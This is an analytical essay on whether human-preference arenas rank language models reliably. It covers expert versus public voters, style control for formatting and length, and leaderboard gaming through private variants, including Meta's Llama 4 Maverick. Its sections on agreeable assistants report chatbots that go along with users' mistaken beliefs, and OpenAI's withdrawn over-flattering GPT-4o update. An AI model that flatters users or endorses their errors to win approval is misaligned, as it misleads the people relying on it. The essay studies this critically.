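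Wu and colleagues don't compare MedArena's ranking with a public arena's ranking on the same date. The comparison would be useful but hard to interpret, because the two sites differ in their questions as well as their voters. If a model ranked lower with clinicians, the reason could be that doctors judge its answers more strictly or that it is weaker in medicine than in other subjects. To tell which, someone would have to show the clinicians' battles to members of the public and collect their votes.

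*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more revealing contrast with public voters. Its voters compare answers to questions about scientific literature, such as what currently makes large RNA molecules hard to study. Each answer cites papers and appears as plain text, so no model can gain from bold type or bullet points. The site began with 102 researchers, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour's training. By January 2026 it had 20,832 votes on 47 models, with OpenAI's o3 in first place.

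Zhao and colleagues estimated how citations affected the votes and compared the result with that from Search Arena, a public arena for models that search the web. A positive number in the table means that citations of that kind made an answer more likely to win.

| Effect on the vote | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the answer | +0.155 | +0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant or contradict the answer | −0.154 | +0.27 (irrelevant only) |

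Visitors to Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones, whereas the researchers who voted in SciArena penalised irrelevant citations. The researchers' knowledge seems to explain the difference, since they may recognise a cited paper and remember that it is about something else. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two arenas showed their voters different answers, and a model rather than a person sorted SciArena's citations into good and bad. Still, it seems unlikely that different answers alone would lead one group to reward bad citations and the other to penalise them.

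The researchers' votes also looked fairly reliable when checked. Three of SciArena's makers reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and judged 9 per cent to be wrong and 17 per cent debatable. Surge AI, by contrast, had disagreed with 52 per cent of the public votes it reviewed. SciArena's makers had an interest in finding few errors and Surge AI in finding many, so the true gap is probably smaller.

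*Ideation Arena* (2026) shows how far such votes can be trusted where nobody can check them. A panel of 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on research ideas proposed by models. Two panel members agreed on the better idea only 56.8 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. Yet the combined votes produced a very reliable order: when the organisers recalculated the ranking from random halves of the panel, it correlated with the full ranking at 0.98 on average. The votes can't establish whether that order is right, because that depends on which ideas would succeed if someone tried them.

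### The same clinicians as voters and reviewers

Studies that compare experts with the public usually vary both the judges' training and their task. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) kept the judges the same by having clinicians both choose the better of two anonymous answers and score each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score means the answer is unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable. The study's platform has 26,804 votes from more than 700 clinicians, and 5,168 of the comparisons have all the scores needed to compare a clinician's vote with that clinician's own scores.

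Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, because in 46.0 per cent of votes the chosen answer was either less safe than the rejected one or equally safe.

| The chosen answer's score, compared with the rejected answer's | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When clinicians gave the two answers different scores for harmlessness, they voted for the one they scored as safer 93 per cent of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). When the scores for accuracy differed, they voted for the one they scored as more accurate 97 per cent of the time. These figures may somewhat overstate the agreement between votes and scores, since a person who has just chosen an answer may score it generously to be consistent. Even so, the agreement is much stronger than the paper's title suggests.

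Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness, which they treat as surface features, predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the surface features reached 0.59, accuracy and harmlessness 0.55, and a model that used everything only 0.73. Completeness seems more than a surface feature in medicine, where an incomplete answer may leave out the advice to go to hospital. The two sets of features also overlap a great deal.

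The votes did not show how bad the answers were, because the less bad of two wrong answers still wins a head-to-head vote. Clinicians found a serious fault in 89.9 per cent of the answers about electrocardiograms, the traces that record a heartbeat. The model that clinicians preferred overall, GPT-OSS-120B, got a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of its ratings, compared with 7.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. The models faced different cases, so the two rates are not directly comparable. A hospital would still want to know about the 18.0 per cent, and it could not have learned this from the votes, even though doctors cast them.

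### Knowledge, care and taste

Experts and the public can disagree because the public doesn't know something, hasn't checked, or likes different things. One way to tell these apart is to give the expert's reason to a voter who disagrees. A voter who learns that Floga doesn't exist, or that a recommended dose is dangerous, will presumably withdraw their vote, but one who learns that a sentence is a cliché may still like it. Many preferences don't change in response to an argument, but some do. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, for example, some judges were willing to change their vote after seeing GPT-4's verdict.

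Lay readers and experts seem to prefer stories for different reasons. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, gathered five earlier studies in which 101 readers had rated 1,471 human and AI stories. For each reader, they trained a program to predict from 17 measurable features which of two stories the reader would prefer, then checked which features it relied on. The readers fell into two groups, although the program's inputs didn't include their literary training. One group was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm and shifts of emotion. Literature students were spread across both groups.

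However, the lay readers and the critics rated different stories. Many of the lay readers judged film synopses by amateurs and a small AI model, while some of the critics judged stories from *The New Yorker*. A program can't learn that a reader cares about rhythm if all the stories have much the same rhythm, so part of the pattern may come from the stories rather than the readers. The share of comparisons that AI won in these studies ranged from 58 per cent among business students to 2 per cent among one group of critics and writers. Because the stories differed, these figures are weak evidence of how much those readers would disagree over the same text.

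Taste explains much of the disagreement about literary prose, and neither group can correct the other. A publisher who wants to sell novels has good reason to ask general readers, while a prize committee has good reason to ask trained ones. Knowledge still plays some part, because a phrase seems clichéd only to readers who have seen it many times.

On everyday factual questions, the crowd in Wu and Aji's study made mistakes mainly through carelessness, and an arena could reproduce much of the experts' ranking by getting ordinary people to slow down and check. That wouldn't be enough in medicine or scientific research, where checking helps only people who know what to look for. Patients can recognise a kind answer as well as a doctor can, and even a beginner in the field usually picks the better answer when the other is far worse. But laypeople tend to see little difference between good models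 that a specialist could tell apart, and they may favour an answer for a citation that a specialist would count against it.

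## Whether voters reward presentation over substance

Two answers can give the same facts, one in three plain sentences and the other with a heading, five bullet points and a cheerful opening line. If arena voters prefer the second for its style, a model can climb the ranking without giving better answers. In 2024 this seemed a possible reason why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena while Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to test this explanation.

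### How style control works

Style control treats an answer's appearance almost like an extra competitor, with a strength of its own. Software first counts four things in each answer: its length in tokens (words or parts of words), its headings, its passages of bold text and its lists. It then turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

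An extra 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the difference is 0.33, and for very little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where it is 0.02. The software rescales each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation, then adds the four results, d₁ to d₄, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃ + g₄d₄)/400))

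Each g is the number of points that one standard deviation of that feature is worth. The computer estimates the g's and the models' scores together from the recorded votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores, which predict how the models would do if their answers matched in length and formatting.

In this invented example, A and B meet 1,000 times, and only length differs.

| Battles | A's win rate | A's lead |
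|---|---|---|
| 500 with answers of equal length | 54% | 28 points |
| 500 where A's answer is one standard deviation longer | 60% | 70 points |
| All 1,000 | 57% | 49 points |

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 49 points. Style control attributes the difference between the first two rows, a little over 42 points, to length, and leaves A with a lead of 28. These battles can be used to separate A's strength from the effect of length only because the length gap varies. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the estimate of length's effect would have to come from other models' battles.

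LMSYS's estimate from real votes was close to the one in the example. One standard deviation of extra length added about 43 points on the arena scale, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 56 per cent. Lists added about 5 points, headings 4 and bold text 3. These estimates depend on which other features the formula includes, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out, the estimate for lists rose from 5 points to 19.

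After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT stayed in first place.

Style control has since become normal practice. Arena chose the Bradley-Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with such adjustments. In August 2025 the company made the unadjusted model the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there. This implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. The French arena also applies style control by default, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it in the ranking method of a rival arena.

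The adjustment covers only what the operators decide to measure. In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone, using an AI model to sort replies into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. These win rates are not adjusted for model quality, so very positive replies may have done well partly because better models wrote them. With tone and emoji in the formula, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customised that version of Maverick for human preference, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

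### Bold text and varied words in 137,293 French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a more detailed study, analysed 137,293 votes from the French arena in which a French-speaking user had picked a winner. The votes covered 116 models. Zilinskas works for the arena. Some users continue the conversation after they vote, so the study measured only the text they could see when they voted.

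The table shows how much a model's odds of winning rose with each standard deviation increase in a feature. The first column shows estimates for each formatting feature alone, the second includes all five together, and the third adds answer length and several measures of language. All the estimates control for which models were competing.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language |
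|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Blocks of code | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

In an even contest, 19 per cent higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50 to 54 per cent, and 11 per cent higher odds raise it to just under 53. These advantages are small in a single battle but larger than many of the gaps between leading models. Nearly all of the apparent effect of lists disappears after controlling for length, and what remains could be chance.

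Variety of vocabulary is the average share of different words in each run of 50 words. It is almost unrelated to an answer's length, so longer answers can't explain its link with winning. It could still reflect content, because a more specific answer needs more terms. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words, as a rough way of removing names, the figure fell only to 13.3 per cent.

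LMSYS found that length mattered far more than bold text, while the French study found the reverse. The figures aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS measured relative differences in length and the French study measured absolute ones. An extra 100 tokens may matter in a short answer but go unnoticed in a long one. The French votes fit this explanation. One standard deviation of extra length went with 45 per cent higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6 per cent among longer ones.

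Bold text had a weaker link with winning in longer conversations. In an analysis of formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30 per cent higher odds of winning when users voted after one question, but only 7 per cent when they had asked two or more. When the analysis also included length and language, the figures were 16 and 3 per cent. Perhaps people rely less on appearance after they have seen how a model handles a follow-up question. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more carefully anyway. About 89 per cent of the votes came after a single question, so the ranking mostly reflects the conditions in which the link between bold text and winning is strongest.

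The link appeared in all 14 subjects that had enough votes to analyse. The increase in odds was 64 per cent for politics, 44 for law, 36 for health and 15 for education, though the order is uncertain because some groups were small. Translation, which seldom has a key point to emphasise, was the only type of task that did not show the link. Its estimate was slightly negative, which could be due to chance.

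Adjusting for formatting alone left the ranking broadly similar, but some models moved far. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also covered length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. The arena's own website adjusts for length and formatting, and on 27 July 2026 it ranked GPT-5.3 first. Without that adjustment, GPT-5.3 fell to 47th and Mistral Medium rose from 28th to 2nd.

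### Whether adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks

Most people who follow AI would expect GPT-5.3 to be a better model than Mistral Medium, which may suggest that style control corrects the ranking. For evidence that didn't depend on such expectations, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with results on capability benchmarks, which voters can't influence. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

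| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
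| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but the differences are all within the range of chance, so they don't show that either the raw or the adjusted votes match the benchmarks better. For Epoch's index, the most comprehensive of the seven, the change was −0.014, with a margin of error from −0.079 to +0.054. The 38 models in that comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether the largest moves were improvements.

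The correlation of 0.717 in the first column gives arenas some support. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, it means that French voters and Epoch's index put about three out of four pairs of models in the same order, though many of those pairs are easy to tell apart. In one striking disagreement, voters put Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5th place and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 15th, although the index gives Flash 140 points and Pro 155. Style control moves them to 12th and 27th, so length and formatting don't explain why voters preferred the model with the lower index score.

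Benchmarks are an imperfect standard for this purpose. Few people ask a chatbot to solve research mathematics, and a model that does this well may still write a poor letter to a landlord. If an arena's ranking matched a benchmark exactly, there would be little reason to collect the votes. The adjusted French ranking was also slightly closer to Arena's ranking than the raw one was, at 0.800 against 0.792, though this difference too could be due to chance.

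### Does formatting sway voters, or do better models format better?

Suppose someone asks how to treat a burn, and the better model puts "do not use ice" in bold because it is the most important instruction. The voting record doesn't show whether a voter chose that answer for its advice or its bold text. Style control removes a bias if formatting sways voters regardless of content, but it underrates good models if they also format well. LMSYS gives the similar example of a step-by-step answer to a reasoning problem, which is longer and also more likely to be right.

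More votes of the same kind can't show whether voters reward presentation or substance. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models which used more bold text, headings and lists tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. But the ratings come from the same votes, so this correlation would be expected either if voters rewarded the formatting itself or if they rewarded better answers from models that also happened to format more.

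Randomised trials could test whether formatting itself wins votes by changing an answer's formatting but not its words. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running such trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues also recommend them. An arena could remove the bold from one answer in a random half of battles and see whether that answer won less often. If the French estimates reflect a real effect of bold, the answer's win rate in an even contest would fall by about 3 or 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of bold removed. If bold just accompanies better advice, the win rate wouldn't change. With 10,000 battles in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, so the trial could detect a fall of that size with about a seventh as many votes as the French study used.

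Formatting can make an answer more useful, so a fall in the win rate still wouldn't prove that voters had been fooled. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they were learning. An arena could test this by asking some voters a question about what they had read. If people who saw the bold version understood the advice better, they had a good reason to prefer it. A site can also avoid the problem by showing only plain text, as SciArena does, though length may still influence its voters.

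In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted mistakes, the crowd took off about as many points for bad grammar as for major factual errors, while the experts took off five times as many for the errors. One comparison kept the facts the same, and presentation still affected people's choices. Bad grammar differs from missing bold text, but this is stronger evidence that presentation sways people than any correlation in a voting record.

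The same experiment suggests that a preference for longer answers is not just a bias. Both groups scored the correct answer more than 100 points lower when it was half as long. A shorter answer usually leaves something out, and judges who noticed factual errors objected to omissions as much as the crowd did. The experts' figure is uncertain, but it is a reason for arenas to publish the raw ranking beside the adjusted one, as Zilinskas and colleagues advise.

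### Agreeable assistants

An answer can also win votes by agreeing with the person who asked. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is harder to adjust for than formatting. Software can count headings and bold text, but identifying undeserved agreement requires knowing what the user believes and whether the user is right.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested how people perform when a chatbot goes along with their mistakes. In the study, 24 undergraduates new to machine learning tried to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used one chatbot that corrected mistaken ideas and another that was instructed to go along with them. Both ran on the same model, and the students asked them mistaken questions equally often. Students achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot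 and 5 per cent with the agreeable one, a result not statistically different from zero.

One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and spent several more exchanges trying to make that code run. Yet 17 of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. Some thought their results differed because of how they had asked their questions. The students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment didn't differ detectably, though a modest difference could easily have gone undetected with so few people. They did think the corrective chatbot had offered more alternatives and that the program had improved more with it.

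Bo and colleagues didn't collect votes, and their students used the chatbots one after the other. In an arena battle, the user would have seen one chatbot's correction beside the other's agreement, which might have raised a doubt. But a beginner would still have to decide which chatbot was right. Students who had worked with both for ten minutes or more found them equally helpful, so it seems optimistic to expect an arena visitor to spot the problem after one question.

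A larger experiment found that people can like the more accurate assistant less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. One put accuracy and independent judgement first, one asked for mild flattery, one asked for strong flattery, and one left the model's normal behaviour unchanged. In automated tests, all four versions answered neutral exam questions about equally well, but they performed very differently when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, each with one of the four versions, and rate it out of five. The last two columns show how much higher each version's ratings were than those of the accuracy-first version, after statistical adjustment.

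| Instructions | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53% | 82% | | |
| None added | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mild flattery | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strong flattery | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that best withstood pressure got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it less than the model without added instructions. But this doesn't show that they preferred false answers, because the ratings came from discussions about matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and accuracy was tested on other tasks. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way it was expressed, and a warmer assistant that kept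 its position might have got higher ratings.

Adding flattery did not detectably increase approval. The model without added instructions was already agreeable, taking the user's side on 72 to 80 per cent of questions in three tests where 50 per cent would have been neutral. In a second task, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and an AI grader found no significant difference between versions in the quality of the final drafts. Agreement did much more harm to the students in the study by Bo and colleagues, who often started with a mistaken idea and needed someone to correct it.

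### From approval to training

These experiments measured ratings and results, so any conclusion about arena votes is an inference. The comparisons that developers use in training provide more direct evidence. Naveed and Fain cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people's recorded preferences could favour responses that agreed with the user, even when those responses were no more truthful. A model trained to win such comparisons may learn to agree with users.

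In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was excessively flattering. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the flattery to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI said the new signal "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping the flattery in check.

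The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, who judged one reply at a time from a model they knew. The episode is therefore evidence about training on quick approval, not about the accuracy of any arena's ranking. Arena votes also express quick approval, so a developer who trained on them would run a similar risk. The size of that risk depends on how often voters reward agreement when they compare replies directly, and on what other signals the developer uses to limit it.

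## Whether a developer can climb the leaderboard without a better model

A developer can also raise its arena score by entering many versions of a model under codenames and publishing only the one that scores best. Arena allows this. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the operators add an unreleased model with an anonymous label and collect votes until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes. They then send the result privately to the developer and remove the model. The public never sees the score of a version that the developer doesn't release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests and more than 400 public models.

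*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that private testing and several other practices favoured a few large companies. It drew on records of about 2 million battles and studied 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, which makes language models and enters them in the arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few battles. LMArena, which also had an interest in the outcome, disputed many of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. However, the two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests.

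### Twenty-seven variants from one company

LMArena didn't publish who was behind each codename, so Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Models sometimes misidentify their developer, so a few of these attributions may be wrong. The count also covers the weeks before Meta's launch, and other companies may have tested as many variants before theirs.

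Changes at the top of the leaderboard also suggest that companies tested several variants at once. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model took it back a day later. Singh and colleagues point out that Google could hardly have developed and tested the second Gemini model in the week after the first.

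LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger laboratories tested more because they made more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted only four from Cohere, but they covered a shorter period and only the main arena. They had entered those four for their own experiments.

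The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. LMArena published rules for testing unreleased models on 1 March 2024, so that practice was public. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which implies that the existing rules didn't include this. Cohere's researchers learned about multiple-variant testing by asking the organisers in November 2024. A developer who relied on the published rules could easily have entered only one version while a competitor entered 27.

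### How much of the gain is luck

Publishing only the best score among many variants can raise a model's score in two ways. The winning variant may have drawn more favorable voters by chance, or voters may prefer it to the others. Only the gain from luck disappears as new votes arrive.

Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model. Their scores will differ by chance, and on average the highest will be about two standard errors above the true value. If each copy gets 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, its win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points (0.5/√3,000), or about 6.3 points on the arena scale. The highest score would be about 13 points too high. With only 1,000 votes per copy, it would be about 22 points too high, which is most of the gap between the first and tenth models on the text leaderboard.

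Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052, with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points, and the other scored 1069, with a margin of 19 to 23. Four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, replied that the margins overlap, so there is no evidence that the two scores differ by more than chance. That is true, but Singh and colleagues knew the copies were identical and did not need to show a real difference. If the margins are the usual 95 per cent ones, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Two copies would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The experiment shows that chance alone can separate two copies by several places on the leaderboard, and a company that sees both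 scores can choose the higher one. Arena's current display would at least show the copies as tied.

LMArena estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This seems reasonable, because the highest score among 50 equally good models would be about 2.25 standard errors too high. That is 14 points by the calculation above, or slightly less if some votes are ties.

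The preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger simulated gains than LMArena's 11 points: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants elsewhere. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since choosing from more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen width, which determines the size of the gain. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives neither figure. LMArena's figure is the better estimate of the part of the gain that comes from luck.

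New votes gradually remove the part of the score due to luck, because they are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. If the best of 27 copies starts with a 13-point bonus from 3,000 test votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the bonus to about 6 points, and 27,000 new votes would reduce it to about 1. A score based only on new votes would have no bonus. But in 2025 LMArena announced a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from testing. The bonus was therefore largest at launch, when a high rank is most useful for publicity.

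### When voters really do prefer the chosen variant

Companies have little reason to test identical copies. In practice, they test versions with different training or settings, and some of those will suit arena voters better than others. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which had done slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error just overlap, but the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one version. New votes wouldn't remove a gain that comes from choosing the version voters prefer.

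The table shows the expected result of choosing the best of 27 variants after 3,000 votes each. The first column is the standard deviation of the variants' true arena strengths, and the others compare the chosen variant with the average one.

| True spread among variants | Lead in test score | Lasting part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 points | 33 | 28 | 5 |

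If the variants differ a lot, most of the gain is real, meaning voters will keep preferring the chosen model. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the arena "helps providers identify their best models". That is a good defence if the variants voters like are also better in other ways.

Whether choosing the variant that voters like most gives users a better model depends on how closely voters' preferences match quality among one company's variants. Suppose the company picks a variant two standard deviations above average in voter appeal. Its arena score rises by the same amount whether or not the variant is more accurate. If the correlation between appeal and factual accuracy is 0.3, the variant will on average be 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy (0.3 × 2), so users get a somewhat more accurate model. If the correlation is −0.3, perhaps because the most appealing variants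 agree too readily with users, the variant will on average be less accurate than the company's typical one.

Private testing is most harmful where votes are already a poor guide to quality. Any model may win some votes through formatting or flattery, but a company that tests 27 versions can look for the one that gains the most from them.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 is the best-known example. Meta entered a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which it had customised to appeal to people. According to the NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 private variants before one model appeared publicly in second place. The abstract doesn't name the provider, but the preprint identifies it as Meta.

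The Maverick that people could download was a different model, without this tuning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the released version had no tuning for the arena at all, "so it's further down", and said that people should be careful with some of these benchmarks.

In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the arena, and said it would change its rules. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers to confirm in writing that a model with an early public score was identical to the one they intended to release. If the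 two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Luck probably doesn't explain the difference, since Meta's own chief executive attributed it to tuning. The case shows that a developer can get a higher rank by tuning a model for arena voters. It doesn't show that the tuned version was worse at anything else, and some people may have enjoyed talking to it more. But anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the arena ranking got a different model from the one voters had rated.

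The written confirmation deals with that problem, but a company can still test many variants, choose the one voters like best, and truthfully confirm that it will release that one.

### Training on the voters' questions

A company that runs its own model also receives every prompt the arena sends to that model, so the companies with the most battles learn the most about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models had received 19.2 per cent of all arena data and OpenAI's 20.4 per cent. The 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of battles, while no model from Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent.

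LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. It also disputed Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and said the correct share was 40.9 per cent. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues' figure, which is 8.9 per cent in a later version of the preprint, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's number.

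Under the Bradley-Terry model, playing more battles doesn't directly raise a model's score, contrary to Willison's (2025) suggestion in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that models which stay in the arena longer have more chances to win and rise. A model that wins half its battles against equal opponents has the same expected score after 1,000 battles as after 10,000. The advantage comes from the prompts a developer collects, and private variants bring in more of them. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of arena prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

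Visitors write their own questions, but they often ask the same things, so developers can use old prompts to predict some new ones. Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates in 197,217 single-question conversations that the arena had sent to Cohere's models. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. LMArena limits how many copies of the most common prompts count towards the ranking. This filter, which it strengthened in July 2025, removes about 10 per cent of votes.

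To measure the effect of training on arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their final training data came from arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
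|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of up to 112 per cent according to the abstract. This improvement would equal about 200 points on the arena scale.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, is not the same as the arena. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6 per cent with the arena's ranking, but a correlation across ordinary models needn't hold for models trained on arena data. The experiment shows that such data helps a great deal on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how many points a model would gain from human voters. A gain of 200 points is probably far too high an estimate for a leading company that already trains on plenty of other conversations.

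Singh and colleagues see the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to the arena rather than improved generally. But as the comparison of LLaMA and Vicuna showed, training on conversations can make a model much better at open-ended replies without raising its MMLU score. Training on people's real questions may have made the Cohere model more useful. A better test would use open-ended questions from people who had never visited the arena, with judges who checked the answers. If the model trained on arena data did no better on that test, its gain on ArenaHard would look much more like preparation for one test.

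### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 87.8 per cent of open-weight models, 89 per cent of fully open-source models and 80 per cent of company-owned ones. The gap between open and company-owned models is weak evidence of favouritism, because it is fairly small and the open models may have been older or weaker on average.

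Retiring a model can still distort the scores of those that remain, because the mix of questions changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, which has four models, model B beats model D 90 per cent of the time on one kind of task but only 20 per cent of the time on another. If D retires while the first kind is more common, B's record against D is mostly wins, and B avoids most of the losses it would have had later. As a result, B and one other model rank too high, and the other two rank too low.

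This invented case had only four models and extreme differences between tasks, so it doesn't show how far the real ranking was wrong. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to pairings that occur often, which corrects for some models having far more votes than others. But no weighting can show how a retired model would have answered questions that people started asking after it left.

### Dishonest votes

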